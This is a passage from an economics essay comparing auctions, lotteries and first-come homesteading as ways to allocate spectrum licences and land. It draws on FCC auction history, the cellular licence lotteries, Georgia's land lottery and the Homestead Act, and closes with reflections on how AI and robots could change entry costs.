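The FCC reduced the problem by letting bidders withdraw a bid if they paid any shortfall when the licence later sold for less. If Wide withdrew its bid of 35 and somebody else bought the licence for 30, Wide would owe 5 instead of losing 15. McAfee and colleagues also recommend licences of similar size, which make it easier for bidders to switch between them. Milgrom adds that the first mobile phone licences covered such large areas that combining them mattered less.

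Package bidding removes the problem by letting Wide bid, say, 90 for both licences or neither, so it can never be stuck with half a network. But package bidding can create a threshold problem. Suppose the local firms value their licences at 60 each, so they should win, but their current bids are 40 each. To beat Wide, they must add more than 10 between them, and each would like the other to add it. If both wait, Wide wins and 20 of value is lost.

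The number of possible packages also grows quickly, from 1,023 with ten licences to more than a million with twenty. The FCC left package bidding out of its first auctions because of worries about complexity and the threshold problem, although Hazlett and colleagues later argued that the agency should adopt it. New Zealand tried a simplified version in 2013–14, when it sold nine blocks of frequencies vacated by analogue television. Radio Spectrum Management's *About spectrum auctions* describes how firms first bid for generic blocks, then bid again for particular positions in the band once they knew how many blocks they had won.

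### What the sales achieved

The FCC's first auction opened in July 1994 and sold ten paging licences for $617 million. It was designed to sell equivalent licences at equal prices, and five equivalent nationwide licences went for exactly $80 million each. In March 1995, 99 mobile phone licences sold for about $7 billion. *Auctioning the Airwaves* quotes earlier Congressional Budget Office forecasts of $1.3 billion to $5.7 billion for the whole programme, while the White House budget office had expected $12.6 billion.

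By the end of 2008, the FCC had sold 27,484 licences in 73 auctions for $52.6 billion. Hazlett and colleagues estimate a further gain of about $17 billion because the government did not have to raise the $52.6 billion through taxes. The estimate depends on a rule of thumb that each dollar of tax does 33 cents of damage by discouraging work and investment.

Revenue is also an imperfect sign that the right firm won. Milgrom points out that a bidder can value a licence because it keeps a competitor out, rather than for the service it could provide. Suppose a newcomer would earn 40 from a licence, and an existing operator would lose 60 in profits if the newcomer started up. The operator would pay up to 60 to outbid the newcomer, even if it planned to leave the licence idle. The FCC therefore limited how much spectrum one firm could hold in an area, which ensured at least three new competitors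 in each market.

Two European sales in 2000 show how much auction revenue depends on competition. Britain offered five licences for third-generation (3G) mobile phones. It had only four existing operators and reserved one licence for a newcomer, so at least one new firm was bound to win. Thirteen firms bid, and the sale raised about $34 billion, or around €650 per person. The Netherlands also offered five licences in an ascending auction a few months later, but it already had five operators, so newcomers could see that they would probably lose. Only one serious outsider entered, and it dropped out after a rival sent a letter threatening to sue it for bidding up prices. The sale raised less than €3 billion, or about €170 per person.

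Falling enthusiasm for telecoms shares explains some of the gap, but the number of licences also mattered a great deal. Klemperer (2002), who helped design the British sale, concluded that it matters more to discourage collusion, predatory behaviour and attempts to keep rivals out than to get the fine points of auction theory right. A sealed-bid auction can help, because a strong firm cannot see a weak one's bid and then top it. But the firm that values the licence most sometimes bids too low and loses.

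The largest American spectrum auction took place in 2020–21, when the FCC auctioned C-band frequencies, which suit fifth-generation (5G) networks. Bidders offered $81 billion, one and a half times the total from all FCC auctions up to 2008, and Verizon alone bid about $45 billion. The FCC announced a price for interchangeable blocks in each area, bidders said how many they wanted, and the FCC raised the price until demand no longer exceeded supply. A second stage assigned the exact frequencies.

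### Signals, unpaid bids and unsold spectrum

Open bidding gives firms information that some have used to divide the market. Hazlett and colleagues describe how a firm could bid $36,000,326 to tell rivals that it wanted licence number 326. A firm could also punish a competitor by bidding up a licence the competitor wanted elsewhere. In a 1996–97 sale with small markets and few rivals, six of the 153 bidders regularly sent such signals and won 476 of the 1,479 licences.

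The FCC responded by making bidders choose from a menu of amounts, which stopped them from signaling to each other through the digits of their bids. In 2008 it also began hiding who had made each bid. This secrecy can hurt small operators, who may want to know whether a large operator is buying the same band, because phone makers will build handsets that use that band for the large operator's customers.

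Generous credit did more damage. In 1996 the FCC reserved a set of mobile licences for smaller companies, gave many of them discounts and let winners pay over ten years, with only interest due for the first four. They borrowed at about 6.5%, when lenders would have charged such firms about 14%. At those rates, owing $100 was equivalent to paying about $67 upfront.

Delayed payment also let bidders gamble. Suppose a licence is equally likely to be worth 3,000 or 1,000. A firm paying cash would offer at most 2,000. A firm that can pay later, and go bankrupt if the licence proves to be worth 1,000, might promise 2,900. Bids after discounts were more than twice the prices in the previous year's unsubsidised sale.

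NextWave, the biggest winner, promised about $4.7 billion for 63 licences and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The FCC took the licences back and resold them in 2001 for about $16 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that bankruptcy law barred the agency from cancelling them. Much of the spectrum sat unused while the case went on.

Payment terms are now much stricter. Under the rules in the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026), winners had to deposit 20% by 13 July, within three weeks of the end of bidding, and pay the rest two weeks later. The FCC issues a licence only after the winner has paid in full. A firm that defaults owes any shortfall when the licence sells again, plus 20% of the lower of the two bids. A firm that defaults on a bid of 100 would therefore owe 44 if the licence resold for 70 (the shortfall of 30 plus 14), and 20 if it resold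 for 120.

India first priced spectrum too low and then too high. In 2008 it issued 122 licences for second-generation (2G) mobile services at a price set in 2001, with the first block of spectrum included at no extra charge. Swan Telecom paid about $340 million for its licences and within months sold about 45% of the company for $900 million, which valued a business with hardly any customers at $2 billion. India's national auditor put the possible loss to the public at up to 1.76 trillion rupees, though this figure was contested. The Supreme Court cancelled the licences in 2012, and in 2017 a court acquitted everyone accused of corruption.

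India then auctioned spectrum with very high reserve prices. A sale in November 2012 raised about a third of its target and attracted no bids for Delhi or Mumbai. In 2016 nobody bid for the 700 MHz band, which is especially good at reaching indoors and across rural areas. The government sold part of that band only in 2022, after cutting the reserve price by about two-thirds.

A reserve price can be reasonable even if it leaves something unsold, because the government may be keeping it for a better user later. McAfee and colleagues make this argument for new technologies that existing operators would resist. But if spectrum sits idle for a year, the value of using it that year is permanently lost.

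### Do high licence fees raise phone bills?

Mobile operators often say that expensive licences mean higher prices and fewer masts. The basic objection is that a fee paid once is the same whatever the operator charges afterwards. Suppose an operator can charge 20 a month and get 10 million customers, or charge 25 and get 7.4 million, and each customer costs 5 a month to serve. The operator earns 150 million a month at the lower price and 148 million at the higher one. A licence fee of 500 million doesn't change which price is more profitable.

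A charge that depends on sales can raise prices. If the government takes 20% of revenue, an operator earns 110 million at the lower price and 111 million at the higher one, so it charges more and has fewer customers. India has charged operators a share of revenue as well as auctioning spectrum.

Fees can also reduce investment if an operator has borrowed so much to buy licences that nobody will lend it money for masts. Investors worried about this after European operators committed more than €100 billion to 3G licences in 2000 and 2001. Several operators had to sell businesses to cut their debts, and the networks arrived late. But fees can't be the whole explanation for the delays, because 3G was also late in countries that gave licences away. In Sweden, Orange won a nearly free licence and abandoned its plans before opening a network.

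American experience also gives the complaint little support. The average price of a mobile call fell from over 50 cents a minute before the 1995 sale to 6.4 cents in 2007. Hazlett and colleagues attribute much of this fall to the new competitors and flat-rate plans that came with the extra licences. Verizon raised its capital spending from about $18 billion in 2020 to $23 billion in 2022, after its C-band purchase. Neither fact shows what would have happened with cheaper licences, but both are hard to reconcile with licence fees having a large effect.

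A government can cause both high licence fees and high phone bills by selling too little spectrum. Two licences will attract higher bids than five if the winners expect less competition, and customers then pay higher prices year after year. Hazlett and colleagues consider it a mistake to restrict or delay sales to raise more money, since consumers gain far more from mobile services than governments collect in licence fees.

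### The FCC's return to auctions

The FCC's general authority to hold auctions lapsed in March 2023, when Congress failed to renew it, and was restored in July 2025. *AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the FCC must now sell at least 800 megahertz of spectrum by 2034. The first auction after the lapse, in June 2026, was held under a separate one-time permission that Congress had given during the lapse.

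The FCC's Auction 113 offered 200 mobile licences that the agency had already auctioned in 2014, according to Telecompetitor's *Cell Towers*. The original winners had defaulted or withdrawn their bids, and the FCC had held the licences ever since. The FCC's *Auction 113* data page lists 17 qualified bidders, 72 rounds over three weeks, and a buyer for every licence. The licences sold for a total of $3.57 billion. The FCC had issued 199 of them by 26 August, according to its *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau Grants Auction 113 Licenses* (2026).

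Verizon provided 89% of the money, paying $3.16 billion for 82 licences, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC announces winners of its recent spectrum auction*. T-Mobile won more licences, 102, for $278 million. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, bought two for $8.5 million. Under the default rule, EchoStar, the owner of the satellite broadcaster Dish, was liable for any shortfall on licences from the 2014 sale. The rule cost it nothing because bidding passed the $2.9 billion needed to clear the debt, according to Inside Towers' *AWS-3 Auction Concludes with All 200 Licenses Sold*.

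The FCC (2026) announced that proceeds had exceeded expectations. The price seems healthy, but it leaves out the large loss from more than a decade of idleness. Analysts quoted by Inside Towers had seen the sale mainly as a prelude to the auction of upper C-band frequencies in June 2027. *Spectrum supercycle* (Blackman, 2026) reports that further American auctions will follow in 2028.

Britain plans a much simpler sale for early 2027. Its regulator will offer 25 megahertz in the 1.4 GHz band as a single block, with one round of sealed bids, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom confirms more details for 1.4 GHz spectrum auction*. Bidders would have no package to assemble, so most of the FCC's auction procedures would be unnecessary.

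### Can land be sold the same way?

In law, spectrum rights closely resemble land titles. Jackson (2009), who helped to design New Zealand's spectrum rights system, explains in *Coase and the New Zealand Spectrum Reforms* that it copied the Torrens register, which many Commonwealth countries use to record who owns land. Holders can divide, combine, mortgage or sell their rights. The reasoning behind second prices, reserve prices and prompt payment applies to building plots as much as to frequencies. A city can use an auction to sell or lease an empty airfield or a strip of reclaimed shore.

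A spectrum regulator can also redraw what it sells, making licences larger if bidders want wide coverage or dividing the band into equal blocks so that a bidder who loses one can bid on another. A council can do this with an empty field, but an occupied street already has its boundaries, and each corner plot is different. Such streets therefore mostly lack the competition between near-identical items that kept prices similar in the FCC's sales.

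The bigger difference is that most land has an owner who hasn't agreed to sell. Suppose a developer values two adjoining plots at 100 together and 20 each alone. In an auction like the FCC's, both would be on offer at once, and the seller would not hold out for more after the developer had bought the first. A private owner could, because the second plot now adds 80 and its owner can ask for nearly all of that. A developer who expects this may never buy the first plot. One solution is for the developer to pay a little now for an option to buy each plot at an agreed price, and to buy only if it has options on both.

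Auctioning private land also leaves the rent with the present owner, who receives the sale price. An auction returns rent to the public only when the public is the seller, as it was with new spectrum licences. Even then, the frequencies usually had existing users. Jackson recalls them as one of the hardest problems in New Zealand's reform, and in the C-band sale the winning bidders had to pay satellite companies about $9.7 billion, on top of their bids, to clear the frequencies early.

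## When does drawing lots work?

A lottery gives every eligible applicant the same chance, whereas an auction favours people with money and a hearing favours people with good lawyers. Drawing lots can be the fairest way to allocate something indivisible that many people want. It works badly when people can gain by flooding the draw with entries, as happened in the FCC's licence lotteries.

### Equal claims and unequal needs

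The philosopher John Broome set out the main argument for lotteries in *Fairness* (1990). He separates claims from other reasons to give someone something. If you have a claim to something, other people owe it to you in particular. Suppose two equally ill patients need the same kidney, and one is a famous surgeon. The surgeon's future patients are a reason to save the surgeon, but on Broome's account they don't strengthen the surgeon's claim.

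Broome holds that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* states the principle for equal claims as "Treat equal claims equally." A council can do that with a water supply by giving ten households a tenth each, but it can't share one building plot this way. Leaving the plot empty would treat all ten households equally and help none of them. A draw still leaves nine with nothing, but it gives each household a one in ten chance of getting the plot, which Broome regards as an imperfect substitute for a share.

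The political theorist Peter Stone defends lotteries in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) because they keep reasons out of a decision. An official choosing between people with equal claims has no good reason to prefer one of them, so any reason that sways the choice is likely to be a bad one, such as friendship or a bribe. President Nixon's aides could put pressure on broadcasters because officials had discretion over licences, but they could not have threatened an applicant with the result of an honest draw.

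A simple draw takes no account of need, so a homeless family would have the same chance of getting a plot as a couple looking for a holiday home. An authority can avoid this by first deciding who is eligible and then drawing only among people with roughly equal claims. It can also give extra tickets to people with stronger claims, as Broome proposes for goods that can't be divided.

Weighted draws have problems too. Suppose one patient needs a drug to survive and another needs it to save a finger. If the first has 99 tickets and the second has one, there is still a 1% chance that the first patient dies so that the second can keep a finger. Broome can reply that fairness is not the only thing that matters and that saving a life outweighs it here. The weights are also hard to set. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin 2016) discusses this objection, which James Kirkpatrick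 and Nick Eastwood raised. Wintein and Heilmann would replace weighted draws with the methods that countries use to divide parliamentary seats. If two villages have claims in the ratio of three to one and there are four plots, they get three and one. This helps much less when there is only one plot.

Applicants for commercial licences differ mostly in ways other than need. When the FCC adopted lotteries for mobile phone licences, Commissioner Quello (1984) objected that "significant differences" between applicants were going unexamined. A firm that would build a better network does not have a stronger claim in Broome's sense, but its customers would be better off if it won. A draw can therefore be fair to every applicant and still give the licence to a firm that would serve customers less well.

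### The cellular lotteries

In 1981 the FCC decided to license two mobile phone networks in each of 734 local markets, one for a telephone company and one for a newcomer. The agency started with hearings for the thirty largest markets. One company sent 240 cartons of binders, and the weight of the applications broke shelves at the FCC, according to Gregson, in *Cellular licenses*. Some participants remembered decisions that depended on a single transmitter site. In 1984 the agency switched to lotteries for the remaining markets.

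Each US citizen could enter once per market. Applicants had to show that they had the money and engineering to build a network. They certified that their own papers were complete, and the FCC reviewed only the winner's, after the draw (*Florida Cellular Mobil Commc'ns Corp. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n*, D.C. Circuit, 1994). Losing applicants could challenge the winner afterwards.

*Raising Revenues with the Auction Option for the Telecommunications Spectrum* (Gattuso, 1989) gives the number of applications at each stage. The averages per market follow from those totals.

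| Markets, largest first | Method applicants expected | Applications | Average per market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 90 | Hearing | Under 1,200 | 13 |
| 91 to 120 | Lottery | Over 5,000 | 170 |
| 121 to 305 | Lottery | Almost 93,000 | 500 |
| Rural areas | Lottery | Over 288,000 | 670 |

Applications multiplied even as the markets became less valuable, but entering still made sense. Gattuso reports an investment bank's estimate that a rural licence was worth about $20 for each potential customer, so one covering 100,000 people was worth about $2 million. With 670 entries, each entry was worth about $3,000 on average.

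Businesses called application mills sold copies of the same engineering and financial documents to thousands of customers, many of whom had no plans to run a phone network. Gregson mentions a plumber, an accountant and a welder among the winners, who typically sold their licences to companies that did plan to run one. The FCC's chairman, Mark Fowler, told a senator in 1985 that many applicants had "viewed this lottery as a sweepstakes". Later that year, the agency had to find somewhere to store the applications before it could set dates for the next draws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The FCC voted to speed up cellular licensing* (1985).

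Applicants also pooled their chances. Suppose 600 people enter a draw for a licence worth $2 million, and 300 of them agree to share it if any of them wins. Alone, each has a 1 in 600 chance of $2 million, while in the pool each has a 1 in 2 chance of about $6,700. The average winnings are the same, but many more people will pay to enter for an even chance than for a remote one. The FCC had made this possible by allowing people to own up to 1% of competing applicants. For the rural draws, it banned any shared ownership and the sale of applications before it granted the licence.

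The mills found a way round the ban. Customers of one firm, The Cellular Corporation, signed "risk sharing" agreements that had much the same effect as the forbidden pools. In 1992 an FCC judge found that the firm had set out to evade the rules. Some years later the commission also found that the agreements broke the rules but granted 19 of the applications anyway, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC Grants RSA Permits Once Called Lottery Scam*.

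Strict enforcement was slow. Florida Cellular won the draw for part of Maryland in November 1989. One of its shareholders, who had bought 0.85% of the company years earlier and moved house without telling it, also owned 5% of a rival applicant. The FCC rejected both applications, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in July 1994, nearly five years after the draw.

Hazlett and the economist Robert Michaels estimated that applicants wasted between $500 million and $1 billion on the cellular lotteries, or $0.7 million to $1.4 million for each of the 704 markets that used them. The hearings for the thirty largest markets attracted nearly 200 applications. If each cost $130,000, an FCC staff estimate that Gattuso cites, applicants spent about $0.9 million per market. The lotteries therefore wasted roughly as much per market as the hearings, even though the lottery markets were worth far less.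 Each lottery application cost much less, but many more people applied.

The lotteries took about a year, compared with eighteen months for a hearing, but the last cases dragged on. In 1997 Congress told the FCC to use auctions instead. Applicants for seven rural licences sued over the cancelled draws (Gregson 2001, *Lawsuit seeks $148M from FCC for reneging on lottery procedures*). In 2002 the FCC was still working out how to award four rural licences whose original winners had dropped out or failed its checks. Kwerel and Strack, two FCC staff members, looked back on hearings, lotteries and auctions in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* (2001) and judged auctions the best.

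### Oil and gas leases

The federal government also held lotteries for oil and gas rights on public land, and they attracted a similar trade. The Cato Institute quotes an advertisement headed "OIL LOTTERIES CAN MAKE YOU RICH!", which asked for at least $2,650 to take part. Some filing services charged several times the cost of filing, and some "guaranteed" a win. Many customers lost thousands of dollars.

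Congress ended this system with the Federal Onshore Oil and Gas Leasing Reform Act of 1987, which required the government to offer each parcel at auction first. Parcels that received no bids remained available without competition until Congress ended that option in 2022.

### Georgia's land lottery

In the early nineteenth century, Georgia gave away most of its land by lottery. The last lottery, in 1832, distributed land that belonged to the Cherokee Nation. The Cherokee farmed this land, and their corn harvests compared well with those of white farmers nearby. They were fighting in court to keep it. The US Supreme Court ruled that year that Georgia's laws had no force there, but the state held the lottery anyway. In 1838 soldiers began forcing the Cherokee west, and thousands died.

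*Shocking Behavior* (Bleakley and Ferrie, 2015) describes a simple procedure. Every man over 18 who had lived in Georgia for three years got one ticket, and those with a wife or young children got a second. Widows, orphans, soldiers and disabled people could enter too. Officials put about 85,000 slips with names in one drum. They filled a second drum with 18,309 slips that each gave the location of a 160-acre parcel, plus enough blanks to bring the total to the number of name slips. They then drew one slip from each drum at a time. Winners paid an $18 fee and could sell their claim immediately, without visiting the land.

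Bleakley and Ferrie calculate that about 98% of eligible men registered. Entrants didn't need an engineering plan and couldn't improve their odds by spending more, so in that narrow sense the lottery was much better than the FCC's. But it was fair only to the people entered in it, and it excluded the Cherokee, who had the strongest claim to the land.

Because chance alone picked the winners, economists can use the lottery to study what a windfall does to a family. Bleakley and Ferrie found about 14,000 men in the 1850 census whose children's ages and birthplaces showed that the men had been eligible, then looked for their names in a published list of winners. Winners and losers had been very similar before the draw. By 1850 the winners were about $750 richer on average, equivalent to five years' pay for an unskilled labourer. Some names were inevitably matched wrongly, which probably makes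 the measured gap smaller than the real one.

Bleakley and Ferrie, in *Up from Poverty*, found that the lottery mainly moved men from the middle of the wealth distribution to the top and did little for the poorest. Winners spent some of their gains on buying people, and eight years after the draw they owned one more slave on average than losers did.

The benefits did not last into the next generation. Winners had about 3% more children than losers but were no more likely to send them to school. Their sons were no richer or more literate as adults, and their grandchildren were no more likely to go to school. Richer parents in Georgia did generally have better-educated children, but Bleakley and Ferrie conclude that most of that link came from things other than wealth that families pass on.

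This result may not hold everywhere, because schooling in rural Georgia was patchy and children were useful on the farm. *The Long Run Effects of Parental Wealth Shocks on Children* (2024) cites a study of modern lottery winners whose children were modestly more likely to go to college. As in Georgia, the paper itself finds no effect on education for the children of homesteaders who turned out to have oil under their land, but those children were more likely to live in a city. Distributing land widely by lottery can make the winners richer, but it does not dependably equalise their descendants' chances.

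### Entry costs, identity and resale

Georgia limited the number of tickets each person could have, and its eligibility rules were easy to check. The FCC allowed one entry per citizen, which left more than 200 million potential entrants, and relied on paperwork to deter those who weren't serious.

Paperwork is a poor filter for a lottery because people keep entering until a ticket is worth no more than it costs. If the prize is worth 2,000 and the paperwork for each entry costs 20, about 100 people will enter, and together they will spend as much as the prize is worth. This is called rent dissipation. Simplifying the forms does not help, because halving the cost of entry doubles the number of entries.

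A fee works better because the agency can spend the money. If an entry costs 20 in fees and 0.20 in paperwork, about 99 people will enter. They pay the agency about 1,980 and waste only about 20 on paperwork. The FCC introduced filing fees for many services, but Gattuso reports that the flood of applications continued. A high fee also keeps poorer people out, and including them is often the reason for holding a lottery. Capping entries avoids this. With 300 eligible residents and one free ticket each, the total cost of entering is at most 60, however valuable the prize.

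The rules on resale affect who enters. If the winner of a phone licence can sell it, a ticket is worth the same to a plumber as to a phone company, and both will apply. If resale is banned, only people who want to use the prize have much reason to enter. A ban suits things that people use themselves, such as a subsidised flat or, in some Chinese cities, a car number plate. It suits a phone licence badly, because a winner who can't build the network can't sell the licence to someone who can.

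Letting winners resell freely avoids that problem, but they keep the rent. One former FCC official told Gregson that the money went "into the pockets of random Americans". Resale also corrects a parcel's ownership more easily than its boundaries. Georgia's winners could sell a whole parcel within days, but the original boundaries affected farm sizes for generations.

### When AI fills in the forms

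We can only infer how AI would affect such lotteries, because the nearest precedent is the cellular lotteries, when application mills had only photocopiers. The mills still had to prepare one plausible application, find customers and ship boxes. An AI system could write a different, convincing engineering plan for every applicant at almost no cost, so officials could no longer spot mass-produced entries by their identical text.

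In the example above, suppose AI cuts the cost of paperwork from 20 to 0.20 per entry and there is no fee or cap. Entries would rise from 100 to 10,000. Applicants would still spend about 2,000 in total, but if each application costs 5 to check, the agency's bill for checking them all would rise from 500 to 50,000, which is 25 times the value of the prize. The agency could check only the winner, as the FCC did, but then filing a false application would cost almost nothing unless there were a penalty.

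Proof of personhood would help with part of this problem. It is a credential showing that its holder is a real person who has not already entered, ideally without revealing who they are. It would stop one person from posing as thousands and limit entries to the number of eligible people. A town sharing out garden plots by lot could then let residents use AI to apply, because better paperwork would not improve anyone's chances.

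It would not have stopped the cellular mills, because most of their customers were presumably real people entering under their own names. Companies are harder to screen, since one person can own many of them. An agency would have to trace every applicant back to its owners, and Florida Cellular lost its licence because of such a check.

If a lottery for a phone licence were open to every adult in a country and AI assistants entered them all automatically, the winner would almost certainly have no use for the licence. The winner would have to resell it before it could be used, so the lottery would only decide who received the proceeds. The government could instead sell the licence to an operator and divide the money equally, which would give each person the same amount on average without the gamble.

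## What happens when a claim goes to whoever arrives first?

Homesteading gives title to whoever first claims and uses a resource. It appeals to people who think owners should do something to earn their title, which lottery winners do not. It also needs little administration, so societies have often relied on it where no authority could run a sale or a draw. Lawyers call a thing without an owner *res nullius*. Bouckaert (1999) points out in *Original Assignment of Private Property* that every property system, tribal or modern, has to deal with such things.

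### Locke's labour and what it leaves for others

The English philosopher John Locke gave the classic defence of first claims in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). Locke held that the earth originally belonged to everyone in common, but that each person owns their own labour. He argued that people who pick wild apples, or clear and till a field, mix their labour with these things and so come to own them. He added that claimants may take only what they can use before it spoils, and must leave "enough, and as good" for others, a condition philosophers call the proviso.

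Locke thought farmers could usually meet his proviso, that they leave enough and as good for others, because he believed labour creates at least nine-tenths of the value of what land produces. He argued that someone who grows more on ten enclosed acres than a hundred wild acres would yield in effect gives ninety acres to the rest of humanity.

Locke's case for first claims works far better for a field in an empty valley than for a corner plot on the main square. A settler in the valley leaves hundreds of similar fields, but no other plot is as good as the corner, so the first claim to it breaks Locke's proviso that enough and as good be left for others. His labour argument is also weak for the corner plot, since most of its value comes from the people nearby.

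Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), doubted that mixing labour with something explains much about who owns it. If you pour a can of tomato juice into the sea, do you own the sea, or have you wasted your juice? He also saw that a strict proviso would rule out all ownership. Suppose there are ten equal plots and eleven people. Whoever takes the tenth plot leaves the eleventh person with nothing, so that claim is unjust. The ninth claim is then unjust too, because it leaves no plot that anyone else can justly take, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier claim, back to the first.

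Nozick therefore asked only whether a claim leaves other people worse off than if the thing had stayed unowned, counting the benefits they get from living in an economy with private property. An owner who does make them worse off can compensate them. Even under this weaker proviso, the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever they like.

The economist Murray Rothbard, in *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), rejected the proviso because every claim to land leaves less for somebody else, so the proviso could forbid all claims. But he held that people can claim only land they have worked. Robinson Crusoe would own only the part of the island he worked, even if he claimed all of it, and he would still own that part if he later left it idle.

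Once people have claimed everything, the three views give different answers. For Rothbard, latecomers must buy or rent. On a strict reading of Locke, the existing titles are in doubt. For Nozick, the answer depends on whether latecomers are worse off than they would be in a world without any private land. That world would be very poor, so nearly every tenant today is better off. Cheap goods would make the test even easier to pass, since a family with plenty of food and medicine is better off than it would be in a wilderness, even if it can never afford a home near a city.

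The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that the land might otherwise have been owned jointly, not just left unowned. Suppose ten people could share a site that earns a rent of 100 a year, but the first to arrive takes it. The other nine lose nothing compared with leaving the site unowned and unused, but each loses 10 a year compared with equal shares. Much of the dispute over first claims is about which comparison is right, and Nozick gives little reason for comparing with unowned land.

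### What the race costs

A race for land is another case of rent dissipation. Ten equally fast riders competing for a site worth 2,000 can together spend its whole value on better horses, just as ten applicants could spend it on lawyers and paperwork. The better horses don't improve the site, and the riders' gains in speed cancel out.

The loss is smaller if the riders differ. Early economic models assumed identical claimants and predicted that the whole rent would disappear, but according to *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources*, later theory and observation showed that some of it remains. Suppose one rider can reach any given speed for half what the others pay. The others will never spend more than 2,000 each, so this rider can beat them for 1,000 and keep 1,000.

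*The Race for Property Rights* (Anderson and Hill, 1990) describes a less visible waste: settlers racing for land arrive before it is profitable. Suppose a plot is too remote to farm profitably until a railway arrives in ten years. From then on it will earn 100 a year, so at 5% interest it will be worth 2,000 on the day the railway arrives. Until then, anyone living there loses 200 a year.

Somebody who already owned the plot would wait for the railway before farming it. If the first occupant gets title, anyone who waits loses the plot. Moving in a year early costs only 200, so somebody will do that, but somebody else will then come two years early, and so on. This stops at about eight years, when the losses add up to 1,910 with interest and leave the winner almost nothing. The waste is hard to notice because the plot looks like an ordinary farm. The winner of an auction could leave the plot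 empty until it was worth farming.

### The Homestead Act

Under the US Homestead Act of 1862, a settler could claim up to 160 acres of public land and receive title after living on it and farming it for five years. *There's No Such Thing As Free Land* (Mattheis and Raz, 2021) reports that 1.6 million people received roughly 10% of the country's land this way, and *Late Homesteading* (Allen and Leonard, 2024) puts the area at 270 million acres. About three million people applied, so nearly half of the claims never produced a free title. Some of these claimants had bought their land before the five years were up, which the law allowed, but many gave up.

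Anyone could also buy public land that was open to settlers for $1.25 an acre and get title at once. Allen and Leonard explain that land worth less than this attracted only homesteaders, while land worth more also attracted buyers and, because the price was fixed, went to whoever registered first. If an acre was worth $3, the fastest buyer gained $1.75. So charging for a resource doesn't prevent a race if the price is too low. According to Whitney's course notes, *Economics 357*, the government did try to auction land first, but squatters scared off other bidders and got it at the minimum price.

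At noon on 22 April 1889 the US government opened about two million acres in Oklahoma to settlers, and some 50,000 people rushed in from the border to compete for about 12,000 farms and a number of town lots. Others, later nicknamed "Sooners", had slipped in beforehand and hidden. Land offices and courts spent years deciding who had arrived when. In 1893 the Supreme Court ruled against a railway worker who had been living lawfully inside the border and had stepped off the railway's land at noon to claim the plot next to it.

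Mattheis and Raz tested how places settled this way turned out by comparing land on either side of a straight boundary in southern Kansas. Between 1865 and 1870 the Osage nation ceded the land on one side for the government to sell on its behalf, so settlers there had to buy their plots. Settlers on the other side could homestead. Plots were the same size on both sides and only actual settlers could buy, so the main difference was whether people bought their land or earned it by living on it and farming it for five years.

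In 1990, homes just outside the line, on the homesteading side, were worth about half a standard deviation less than homes just inside it. Further east, where settlers had bought land on both sides before the Act, Mattheis and Raz found no such gap.

The researchers think the Homestead Act's conditions attracted people who were unusually good at farming. By 1900 the two sides had similar mixes of jobs. But when the region began to industrialise after 1910, people on the homesteaders' side were slower to leave agriculture, and newcomers and firms preferred the other side. The study can't show whether the Act made the whole country poorer, because some of the missing activity may just have moved across the line.

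*Property Right Acquisition and Path Dependence* finds a similar pattern in satellite data. It compares homesteads with land that settlers bought in the same period, and finds that homesteading has a negative effect on how people use the land now, even though owners of both kinds of land had identical legal rights. Allen and Leonard suggest that early homesteaders were "in the way" of later development.

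### Whose land it was

Douglas Allen argues in *Homesteading and Property Rights* (1991) that the government kept running the race despite the waste because homesteading was a cheap way to hold territory. The Confederacy, foreign powers and Native nations all claimed or wanted parts of the West. Farmers who had to live on their plots occupied the land quickly and in large numbers, and they cost less than an army. An absentee buyer who left a plot empty until the railway came would not have helped hold the territory.

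But 63% of the homesteads in 16 western states date from after 1895, when none of those threats was still serious. Allen and Leonard argue that the remaining threat was legal. The government had taken a great deal of land without a valid treaty, and Native nations were suing. Once farmers had settled on the land, a court might still award them money but could hardly give the land back to the nations.

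One such case concerned the Kiowa in what is now Oklahoma. Federal commissioners altered the text of an agreement, and the new version had too few signatures even with forged ones included. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued. In 1901, while the case was under way, the government opened the land by lottery, and more than 160,000 people registered for about 13,000 farms. The Supreme Court ruled against Lone Wolf in 1903.

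Allen and Leonard also used historical records to separate land that Native nations had ceded more or less voluntarily from land the government had taken. After 1895, homesteaders rather than buyers claimed about 78% of plots, and the share was about 8 percentage points higher on taken land. That gap may not reflect a strategy, since a doubtful title lowers the price of land and buyers avoided cheap land anyway. Montana provides stronger evidence, because 84% of the land that officials had designated for larger homesteads there by 1912 was taken land.

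Homesteaders were rarely the first people to use their land. Locke had offered the "vacant places of America" as an example of land open to anyone willing to work it, but Native people hunted, farmed and lived there. From 1887, Congress broke up reservations into individual plots and opened much of the remaining land to outsiders. Native nations lost 90 to 100 million acres this way, about two-thirds of what they still held. Even Rothbard, who rejected Locke's condition that claimants leave enough for others, held that stolen land belongs to the victims or their heirs. A first-claim rule can't be applied until somebody decides whose earlier use counts, and in the American West the government that wanted the land made that decision.

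### When robots can do the homesteading

Homesteaders earned their land through labour, which screened out people who only wanted something to sell. Suppose a plot is worth 2,000 to anyone who gets title. If five years there would cost an experienced farmer 1,000 in hardship and lost wages and a city clerk 3,000, only the farmer applies. The screening was imperfect even in the nineteenth century. According to one well-known story, claimants swore that they had built a twelve-by-fourteen house without saying that they meant inches.

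If robots can build the house, plough and mend the fences for 100, the clerk will apply too, and so will a company with enough robots to claim ten thousand plots. Requiring owners to live on their plots would still limit each person to one claim. But if AI has pushed wages down, a company could cheaply pay people to live on its plots for five years.

Cheap labour leaves the race about as wasteful, but people claim land decades before anyone has a use for it. In the railway example, suppose robots can occupy the plot for a loss of 20 a year instead of 200. Claimants can then afford to come much earlier, and competition pushes the first claim back to about 36 years before the railway arrives. Over those years the losses again add up to about 1,900 with interest. Few people can predict a railway that far ahead, so many would occupy land that never pays. This matters for satellite filings and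 sites on the Moon, where machines will do most of the occupying.

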